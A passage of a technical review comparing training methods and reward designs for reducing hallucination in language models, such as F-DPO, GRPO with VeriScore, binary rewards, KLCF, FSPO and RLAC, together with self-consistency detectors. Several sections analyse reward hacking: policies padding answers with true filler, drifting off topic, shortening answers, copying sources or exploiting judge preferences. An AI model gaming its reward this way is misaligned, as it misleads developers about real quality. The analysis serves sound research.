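FENCE is a claim checker built by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on claims that people had already labelled. A larger Llama model wrote a critique and a verdict for each claim, and the researchers kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the human label. Training raised the checker's balanced accuracy from 66.4% to 74.7% across ten test sets, close to GPT-4's 75.3%.

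When FENCE finds an unsupported claim, it prompts the model being trained to classify the claim's factuality without any documents. If the output is "unknown", the system treats the fact as unfamiliar and has the model delete the claim. Otherwise, the model uses the critique to correct the claim. FENCE then scores the original and revised answers, and training proceeds much as in FactTune.

Xie and colleagues tested different parts of the method on biographies by Llama 3:

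| Training | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 17.2 | 51.0% |
| FactTune, with Llama 3 as the checker | 18.8 | 13.3 | 58.5% |
| FactTune, with FENCE and its search tools | 20.1 | 12.9 | 60.9% |
| The same, with every false claim corrected | 20.0 | 11.1 | 64.4% |
| The same, with unfamiliar claims deleted instead | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.4% |

Most of the gain over FactTune came from the better checker and the corrections. Deleting unfamiliar claims added only one percentage point, a small difference on a 100-prompt test. Deletion is also a rough method because it depends on the model detecting gaps in its own knowledge. Further rounds of revision kept making the training answers more accurate, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round. This plateau fits FLAME's warning better than the deletion result does.

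The trained model wrote more about well-known people and less about obscure ones, and it declined more often to write about them at all. The test used the same search tools as the training, and the researchers reported no human check of the trained model's biographies.

### F-DPO and its measured hallucination rate

A developer who already has preference data can relabel it instead of collecting new answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called F-DPO in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They started from a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons judged by people and models. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated, and used another prompt to create false versions of correct answers by inserting two or three subtle errors. The final set had 45,000 pairs.

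F-DPO makes two changes to ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. For example, if a rater chose an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra", F-DPO would make "Canberra" the preferred answer. It also replaces m in the loss with

m − λΔh

where Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. Ordinary DPO pushes less as the model learns to separate the two answers. Subtracting λ, which the researchers set to 100, keeps the push strong until m gets close to 100. Pairs that differ in factuality therefore have much more influence than pairs that differ only in style or helpfulness.

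For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the measured hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084. Ordinary DPO lowered it only to 0.302. Swapping the labels without the extra term gave 0.280, and the extra term without swapping gave 0.150, so the extra term accounted for most of the reduction.

GPT-4o-mini, which had labelled the training pairs, also did the measuring. It scored each answer from 0 to 10 without consulting documents, and any score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The rate is therefore the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored poorly, not the share of claims that were false. Its scores correlated with human judgements at 0.8 on a sample, but there are several reasons for caution:

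- GPT-4o-mini missed most unsupported sentences in the tests by Wang and colleagues, even when it had search results.
- Its scores partly reflect something other than truth. It gave one answer 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal actions, and gave F-DPO's refusal of the same request a 9.
- The result depends heavily on the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, untrained Qwen3-8B had a rate of only 0.017, and F-DPO raised it to 0.030.

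Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with a fixed answer key. A larger Qwen model chose the right answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This suggests that F-DPO does make models more truthful, though the fivefold drop probably overstates the improvement.

### What a fixed set of pairs cannot teach

In the Ellery pair, the more accurate answer is also the shorter one, which is the problem that led Chen and colleagues to match lengths in the Meta study. For each prompt, they looked for the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and

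|1 − (length of preferred answer / length of rejected answer)| ≤ 0.1

The Ellery answers have 11 and 17 words, a difference of 0.35 relative to the longer one, so this rule would discard the pair. The fix loses little data if there are enough answers to choose from. About 4,000 prompts still yielded 3,700 pairs.

Changing the training formula to offset length is less predictable. On a set of human comparisons, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that one such method removed 77% to 89% of the extra length DPO had added, but left the model favouring shorter answers where length differed. Another method made answers longer than ordinary DPO did.

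Factual training can reduce unsupported claims without shortening answers. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) also controlled for how much each summary covered when choosing pairs of patient summaries. After training, summaries contained about four more supported claims and were 304 characters longer on average. The share of unsupported claims fell by 8.7 percentage points when measured with one judge model and by 5.8 points when measured with GPT-4o.

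Models can also learn incidental differences other than length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) examined pairs meant to teach models updated facts, in which many rejected answers were correct and differed from the preferred ones only in style. Adding ordinary DPO made all three models tested less accurate than continued training on text alone. The loss was largest for a Qwen3 model, for which only 13% of rejected answers were wrong, and close to zero for a Gemma 4 model, for which 73% were. The paper proposes reversing the labels on pairs that differ only in style and weighting them so that the opposing effects on style cancel out.

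DPO also treats each answer as a whole. In the Ellery pair, it lowers the probability of the entire rejected answer, including the correct statement that Ellery was a Welsh botanist. It likewise raises the probability of false statements in a preferred answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead checks each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

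Length matching does not prevent a loss of general quality. In the Meta study, a model trained with imitation and then length-matched DPO gained 22.8 percentage points in precision, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model's.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied the same length rule to Qwen3-8B, with a smaller gain but less harm to general skills. The share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%, and wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 57.2%. Average performance on ten tests of general skills barely changed, from 61.6 to 61.2. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, wrong answers to short questions fell only from 68.7% to 68.5%.

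Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the limited gains to collecting the pairs only once, from the starting model. Even the preferred answers contain errors, and the model keeps learning from them after it has changed. If every sampled answer repeats the same false claim, no pair can correct it. When training introduces a new kind of mistake, the fixed set has no example of the checker rejecting it.

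## Fact-checking scores as a live training reward

Online reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO avoid the limits of a fixed set of preference pairs by having a fact-checker score the policy's latest answers throughout training. But every training step has to wait for the checker, and the policy gets thousands of chances to find answers that score well without being good.

### Meta's three-part reward

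Chen and colleagues at Meta tried to deal with both drawbacks in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to reason before answering, first by imitation and then with GRPO, sampling four answers to each prompt. VeriScore counts the verifiable claims in each answer, T, and the supported ones, F. The reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where B is 1 if the answer beats a reference answer to the same question and 0 if it does not. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

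The first term is factual precision, with one added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also penalizes very short answers, because one supported claim out of one now scores 0.50, while 20 out of 20 scores 0.95. In the earlier GRPO example, plain precision reinforced only answer D, a single correct sentence. The adjusted formula gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 0.67, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.50, so training would reinforce A (14 of 20 claims supported) and C (7 of 10) and discourage D.

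The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before. The third term checks relevance and general quality. To compute B, the original Llama model writes its own answer to the question and judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. The prompt tells the model that it need not consider factuality, which VeriScore already covers.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. At that speed, checking 16,000 answers (four for each of 4,000 prompts) one after another would take 22 days. Chen and colleagues processed all the sentences of an answer at once, did the same with the claims, and ran the web searches in parallel. This cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or less than a day for all 16,000. The checking still used 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as updating the policy did.

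These are the averages over six test sets, with GPT-4o judging which answers were more helpful:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO and DPO reached almost the same precision, but the last column matters for choosing between the two models. Results also varied widely around the averages. On biographies, more than half of the GRPO model's claims were still unsupported, and its win rate ranged from 47.1% on one set of difficult prompts to 65.2% on another test set.

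One sample question was about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists, and the trained model left out such inventions. It also added filler, such as the claim that the hospital had changed over the years by "adapting to the needs of the city". VeriScore skips unverifiable statements, so such filler does not lower the reward.

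Chen and colleagues considered human checking too expensive, so no person checked the trained model's facts. They ran VeriScore with different models in training and in the final test, which gives some protection against a policy that has only adapted to one judge's quirks. But both versions follow the same procedure, so they would share its blind spots.

### A higher score for worse answers

The reported model had λ set to 0 and μ set to 0.1, so its reward contained no detail term at all. The researchers chose these values after training the model with five versions of the reward:

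| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

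Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points but made the answers less helpful than the original model's. Adding a small reward for detail increased the number of supported claims and raised precision further, to the highest of the five models. However, this model was also the least helpful of the five, and its win rate fell to 36.9%.

Rewarding detail also made the answers more precise, even though longer answers usually contain more errors. This can happen when an answer drifts off topic, as the Leon Wildes answer does with its long list of facts about immigration law. A model is more likely to be right about a broad subject than about one lawyer, so drifting raises both precision and the number of supported facts.

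The ablation also helps explain why GRPO did better than DPO. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision, without testing relevance. When GRPO also used precision alone, its win rate was 43.5%, about 6 points above DPO's. Adding the relevance bonus raised it another 11 points. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement in helpfulness came from measuring relevance, and the rest from scoring answers live.

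### How much a relevance bonus can offset

Suppose the policy writes answers with 19 claims each, and the reward is the one used for the reported model. One answer is entirely accurate but off topic, and the others are relevant but contain errors:

| Answer | Supported claims | F / (T + 1) | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 19 of 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Relevant, one error | 18 of 19 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
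| Relevant, two errors | 17 of 19 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Relevant, four errors | 15 of 19 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The bonus makes up for ten points of precision, or two errors in 19 claims. If the relevant answer has more errors than that, the off-topic answer gets the higher reward. Relevant answers about obscure subjects will often have more, given that the original model's precision averaged 45%.

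Giving detail more weight weakens the protection further. With λ at 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the score. An off-topic answer with 39 of 39 claims supported then scores 1.34, and a relevant answer with 19 of 19 supported scores 1.35. A single error lowers the relevant answer to 1.29, below the off-topic one. This fits the last row of the ablation, where the heavier weight on detail pushed the win rate back below 50%.

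The bonus also has no effect when all four answers in a group win their comparisons or all four lose, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The bonus probably worked in the reported model because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If their precision differs by only a few points, the 0.1 bonus is enough to determine which answers training reinforces.

### An all-or-nothing reward

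Chen, Asai and colleagues took a different approach in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise:

1. Before training, they search the web for pages relevant to each prompt and store up to ten. They discard prompts with fewer than three pages.
2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
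3. A keyword search picks the eight stored passages that best match each answer.
4. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside the passages and looks for contradictions.
5. GRPO updates the policy, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The judge reads each answer once instead of claim by claim, which lets the system process two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward does. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with several alternatives. They measured the share of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers about a wider range of subjects. They also measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, and averaged ten tests of general skills:

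| Training | Unsupported: biographies | Unsupported: wider subjects | Unsupported: average | AlpacaEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

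The binary reward and VeriScore performed almost equally on the wider subjects, but the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval while the binary model lost less than one. The binary model got slightly worse at following explicit formatting and wording instructions, falling from 87.2 to 85.2 on a test where the VeriScore model rose to 88.7. On short questions, the binary model's wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because it declined to answer more often.

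A general-quality reward made hallucination worse. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one answer, the quality judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### Can a policy game the binary reward?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking" because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. However, a model can still gain reward in at least two ways without becoming more truthful.

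A policy could in principle learn to replace well-documented facts with obscure inventions, because the judge is instructed to pass claims that the stored pages neither support nor contradict. In the Tomas Ellery biography, the wrong birth year would make the answer fail, but the nine species of moss would pass whether or not anyone had described them.

The test results suggest that the policy did not learn to fill its answers with uncheckable inventions on a large scale. The final evaluation was stricter than the reward and counted any unsupported claim as an error, so such inventions would have kept the error count high. After training, the average biography went from 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct, to 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. Errors therefore fell from about 21 to 5 per biography.

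The other way is to write less. If each claim is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and the judge catches every error, the chance that an answer passes is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% for 20 claims

0.97⁵ ≈ 86% for 5 claims

The two answers are equally precise, but the short one earns 1.6 times as much reward on average. Meta's adjusted precision is instead higher for the longer answer here, averaging about 0.92 for 20 claims and 0.81 for 5.

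The drift penalty limits this bias. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence between the policy and the starting model, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and r is the reward. All accepted answers get the same multiplier, so they keep their original proportions to one another while the rejected ones become rare.

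This protects detail better on subjects where the model is more reliable. Suppose the starting model writes 20 claims in 80% of its answers and 5 claims in the rest. If its claims are right 97% of the time and β is small, short answers rise from 20% to 28% of the total. If its claims are right only 70% of the time, long answers almost never pass, and short ones rise to 98%. Users may want the model to write less about subjects it is unreliable on, but the reward alone cannot stop the answers from becoming too short.

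Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with β at 0.001, the policy gave short, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval score. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. But their main 8-billion-parameter model trained at 0.001 without a similar decline, so developers may have to find a safe value for each model by trial and error.

The researchers also stopped training if any checkpoint lost more than 10% on one of the general-skills tests. They used the same tests to show that the model had kept its skills, so the stopping rule may account for part of that result. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the reward works well together with a suitable drift penalty and regular tests of usefulness, but not the stronger claim that it inherently resists gaming.

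It is also unclear how informative the remaining claims are, since a biography can keep the same number of correct claims while replacing specific facts with easier ones. On AlpacaEval, the trained model's unadjusted win rate barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%, even though its answers became shorter, which is evidence against a large loss of specific detail.

### How far the two studies disagree

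Chen and colleagues at Meta report that a VeriScore reward can make answers both more factual and more helpful, while Chen, Asai and colleagues report that it makes answers less helpful. The difference may come from the reward design. The second team describes its VeriScore reward as the percentage of correct claims and mentions neither a relevance bonus nor a detail term. That matches the precision-only reward in Meta's ablation, where the win rate also fell.

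The studies therefore agree that precision alone is a poor reward. They do not show whether the binary reward is better than Meta's full version, because Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test that version. The gap in hallucination is also hard to interpret, because they stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps but typically trained for 2,000 with the other rewards. *Only Say What You Know* makes a fairer comparison by testing the binary reward alongside a VeriScore baseline that includes detail and relevance.

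The failures they describe are similar too. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the VeriScore model added correct but irrelevant information, as in the Wildes answer, or kept to broad statements that were trivially true. They also tried three rewards between VeriScore and their own:

- A VeriScore reward that was 1 above a threshold of 0.5 and 0 below it still depended on the style of the answer and made the model less useful.
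- A reward for the share of claims that no document contradicted led to correct but less relevant statements.
- A 0-to-10 factuality rating from the same judge led the policy to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles.

The first result shows that turning a score into a yes-or-no verdict is not enough. The other two suggest that judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit both matter, although each variant was tested in only one ablation.

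### Rewarding what an answer should contain

A reward can also counter brevity by specifying the content a good answer needs. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes training in which every sentence had to be supported by the evidence. One model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps, because shorter answers were less likely to contain an unsupported sentence. As a remedy, the paper proposes a rubric listing the points that an answer to each question should cover.

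Rubrics can cause the opposite problem. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that rewarding coverage of a rubric made answers more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary and false content. On a set of health questions, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in only 22.1% of comparisons. When they also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the figure rose to 74.1%, with similar coverage of the rubric.

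In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a checklist for each question from facts the model can already state. Their method, KLCF, does all its document searches before training. The starting model writes eight answers to each question, and a checker compares their claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist. KLCF also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

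During training, a judge marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The factual part of the reward in the main experiment is

¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness

Recall is the share of all items that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share of the items it addresses that it states correctly, and truthfulness is the small model's average score for all the answer's claims. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

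This protects relevance much more than a bonus of 0.1 does. An off-topic answer that covers nothing on the checklist scores 0.50 at most, even if every claim is true. A relevant answer scores 0.66 if it states six of ten checklist items correctly, gets one wrong, omits three and has an average truthfulness of 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Precision and recall here are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and win rates are for LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs:

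| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 44% | 66% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42% | 68% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72% | 37% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55% | 68% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the highest factuality scores and the least helpful answers, much as rewarding precision did in the Meta study. Rewarding the checklist alone made answers fuller but barely more accurate. Combining the two rewards kept recall slightly above its starting level, with somewhat lower precision than truthfulness alone.

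KLCF is also faster than FActScore. With parallel processing, it scored an answer in 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore, though KLCF first needed about 20 hours of preparation. However, its checklist contains only facts that the starting model already produced, so it cannot reward the policy for adding others. The truthfulness model judges claims without consulting evidence and stays fixed while the policy changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the starting model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, although checking the claims against Wikipedia beforehand should remove many of them.

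When the user supplies the documents, a policy can also score well easily by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that policies exploit faithfulness rewards this way and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. It also cites earlier research on AI search engines, in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that readers found less useful.

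### Rewards for single statements

A single score for the whole answer does not show which claim was wrong. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLFH, a method that assigns a reward to each statement. The model being trained splits its own answer into statements, compares each one with passages from Wikipedia, and gives it one of five verdicts from correct to wrong, with separate labels for hedged statements and for those the passages cannot settle. It then rates how informative each statement is from 1 to 5.

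The reward for truthfulness is

α × f(verdict) × |g(informativeness)|

where f is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and g gives important statements more weight. The algorithm applies this reward at the point in the text where the statement ends. A second reward for each sentence grows with the informativeness of its statements, though more and more slowly, to discourage refusals and very short answers.

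Training raised the average FActScore of Llama 3.1 8B across three test sets from 0.639 to 0.686. With a single reward for the whole answer, the score reached only 0.647, which supports the case for finer feedback. However, the trained models were more cautious. After training, a Qwen2.5 model answered 59% of biography requests, down from 73%, and its answers contained fewer correct and incorrect facts.

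Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a policy that judges itself might generate false answers and validate them, but they found no sign of this in the final scores, which came from a separate and much larger judge. Llama scored 0.686 when the current policy was the judge during training, and 0.675 when a frozen copy of the starting model was. Qwen scored the same with either. Having documents to consult probably helps, since the policy would have to misread a passage to approve a claim that the passage contradicts.

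Statement-level rewards can also cover the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which matters because training on mathematics and code usually rewards only the final result. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both from early 2025, scored 10 and 13 points lower on precision than comparable models without such training. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and its non-reasoning counterpart got right. They traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning.

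The FSPO method compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence for the question. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with a remark like "Wait". The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

FSPO then adjusts the GRPO advantage sentence by sentence. Suppose a response has an advantage of −0.5 because its final answer is wrong. A supported sentence gets +0.5, so training reinforces it, while a contradicted sentence keeps −0.5. In a response with a positive advantage, a contradicted sentence's advantage is flipped to negative. The model can therefore learn even when every sampled answer to a question is wrong.

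Li and Ng used FSPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 factual questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary training on such problems would be expected to produce much of the mathematics gain, but FSPO also did better than GRPO with the same data and a reward for correct answers only.

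Averaging the sentence scores rewards adding true but useless sentences, as factual precision does. For example, a response with two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral averages 0.25, and adding four trivially true sentences would raise that to 0.63. The policy does not seem to have padded its responses, since they were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, but it could still have replaced useful steps with safer ones.

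### A critic that picks the claim to check

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, much of it spent on claims that are obviously true. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to find the claim in an answer that is most likely to be wrong. An external validator then checks only that claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the policy (the model that wrote the answer) gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0.

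An answer is entirely correct if its weakest claim is correct, so a perfect critic could check that claim alone and reach the same verdict as checking every claim. An imperfect critic misses errors. If an answer has one false claim among 20, a critic that picks one at random finds it only 5% of the time. The critic has to be trained to do much better than that and to keep improving as the policy's mistakes change.

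Wu and colleagues tested this on biographies of a fixed length, using FActScore and Wikipedia as the validator. They updated both models with DPO over repeated rounds, collecting new answers each time. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, they compared RLAC with a repeated version of FactTune, which checks every claim:

| Method | Correct facts | False facts | FActScore | Checks during training |
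|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| FactTune | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more precise and used 5.7 times fewer checks, though its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. The main test covered only 50 people, and FActScore both guided the training and measured the result. The prompts also asked for a fixed number of sentences, so the model couldn't use the easiest way to give the critic less to challenge, which is to write fewer sentences.

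Even so, the policy learned to make fewer claims when the critic was no longer trained. In an experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy's FActScore was slightly higher with a frozen critic (0.825) than with a trained one (0.817). But the number of correct facts fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the frozen critic, and rose to 21.6 with the trained one. By the end, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic picked out were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic, so most of the frozen critic's checks no longer exposed an error. The validator also has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy's FActScore ended lower than it started.

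## Asking the model to check itself

Most of the checkers described so far compare an answer with documents. But searching takes time and money, and some questions have no suitable documents to search. Researchers have therefore tried two ways of checking answers using the model alone. One is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, on the assumption that invented details will vary more than those the model has learned. The other is to show the model its own answer and ask it to look for mistakes. This second method depends entirely on the model's ability to judge its own work, which the first doesn't require.

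### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the first idea to long answers:

1. The model writes a main answer with the randomness turned off.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times with the randomness turned on.
3. For each sentence of the main answer, a judge model reads one of the 20 samples and decides whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
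4. The average over all 20 samples is the sentence's score.

Suppose a model writes that Tomas Ellery, an invented botanist, was born in Swansea in 1871, and 14 of the 20 other biographies it writes of him do not support that. The sentence scores 14/20, or 0.70, which suggests that the model made it up. But a biography that omits a detail counts the same as one that contradicts it, so a true detail that the model seldom mentions can also score high.

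Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in about 73%. SelfCheckGPT's average scores for the passages correlated with the human labels at 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the best score based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its own words. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation was still 0.76. It rose to 0.86 when the judge read the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, so documents are a better check where they exist.

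### Semantic entropy

For short answers, researchers can measure directly how widely the samples spread. Entropy is the standard measure of spread, but ordinary entropy treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2024 to count meanings instead of wordings:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
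3. A formula turns the sizes of the groups into a score.

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. A more exact version weights each answer by its probability under the model, but simple counting works about as well.

Suppose a model gives Ellery's year of birth as 1874 five times, 1871 three times and 1869 twice. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03

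Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If the model answers 1871 all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and

SE = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

The correct year is 1874, so all ten answers are wrong, but the score is the same as for ten correct ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld the source passages to provoke more errors. Each model also answered every question once with little randomness, and the researchers measured how well the entropy of the ten samples predicted whether that answer was wrong.

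Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687.

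The method needs an extra step for longer text, because two biographies may differ only in which facts they mention. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and used a language model to write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the score measured how much these answers and the original claim disagreed. This version also detected false claims better overall than asking GPT-4 about them directly.

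Some mistakes come from how the system groups answers. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the system put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as uncertain.

More recent comparisons are less favourable. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples per question. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer did best, with an AUROC of 0.688, and a simple measure of agreement scored 0.638. Semantic entropy tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones. The models were very small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

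Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, got better results on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B. They scored how well each method separated the problems the model could solve from those it couldn't. With five answers per problem, simple agreement scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. A version of the model trained to predict its own success scored 0.80 without writing any answers first, using about 151 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. Sampling still works, but it requires several full answers per problem and is no longer clearly more accurate.

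### Errors that stay the same

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how many errors sampling misses. They took each model's answer with the randomness turned off, then sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They sampled with less randomness than Farquhar and colleagues did, which makes repetition more likely.

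Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Sampling can therefore detect a smaller share of the errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training might cause self-consistent errors, but they did not test either explanation.

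They then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error. These are the AUROC scores on trivia questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy: varying errors | Semantic entropy: self-consistent errors | Asking the model: varying errors | Asking the model: self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
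| Mistral 12B | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy detected varying errors very well but was useless for detecting self-consistent ones. Scores below 0.5 mean wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. This is expected because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers come with a few stray alternatives that raise their entropy.

Asking the model whether its answer was true worked less well on varying errors but was still somewhat useful on self-consistent ones, so the two methods complement each other to some extent. But on the science questions, asking the model scored only 0.53 to 0.66 on self-consistent errors, which makes it a weak backup.

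A second model helps more. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from a different developer, consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. That figure excludes cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer in most samples but not all, so the true overlap is probably larger. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe (a small classifier) on the second model's internal activity. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 1 to 8 points when the training and test questions came from the same collection.

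### Training a model to vary its answers

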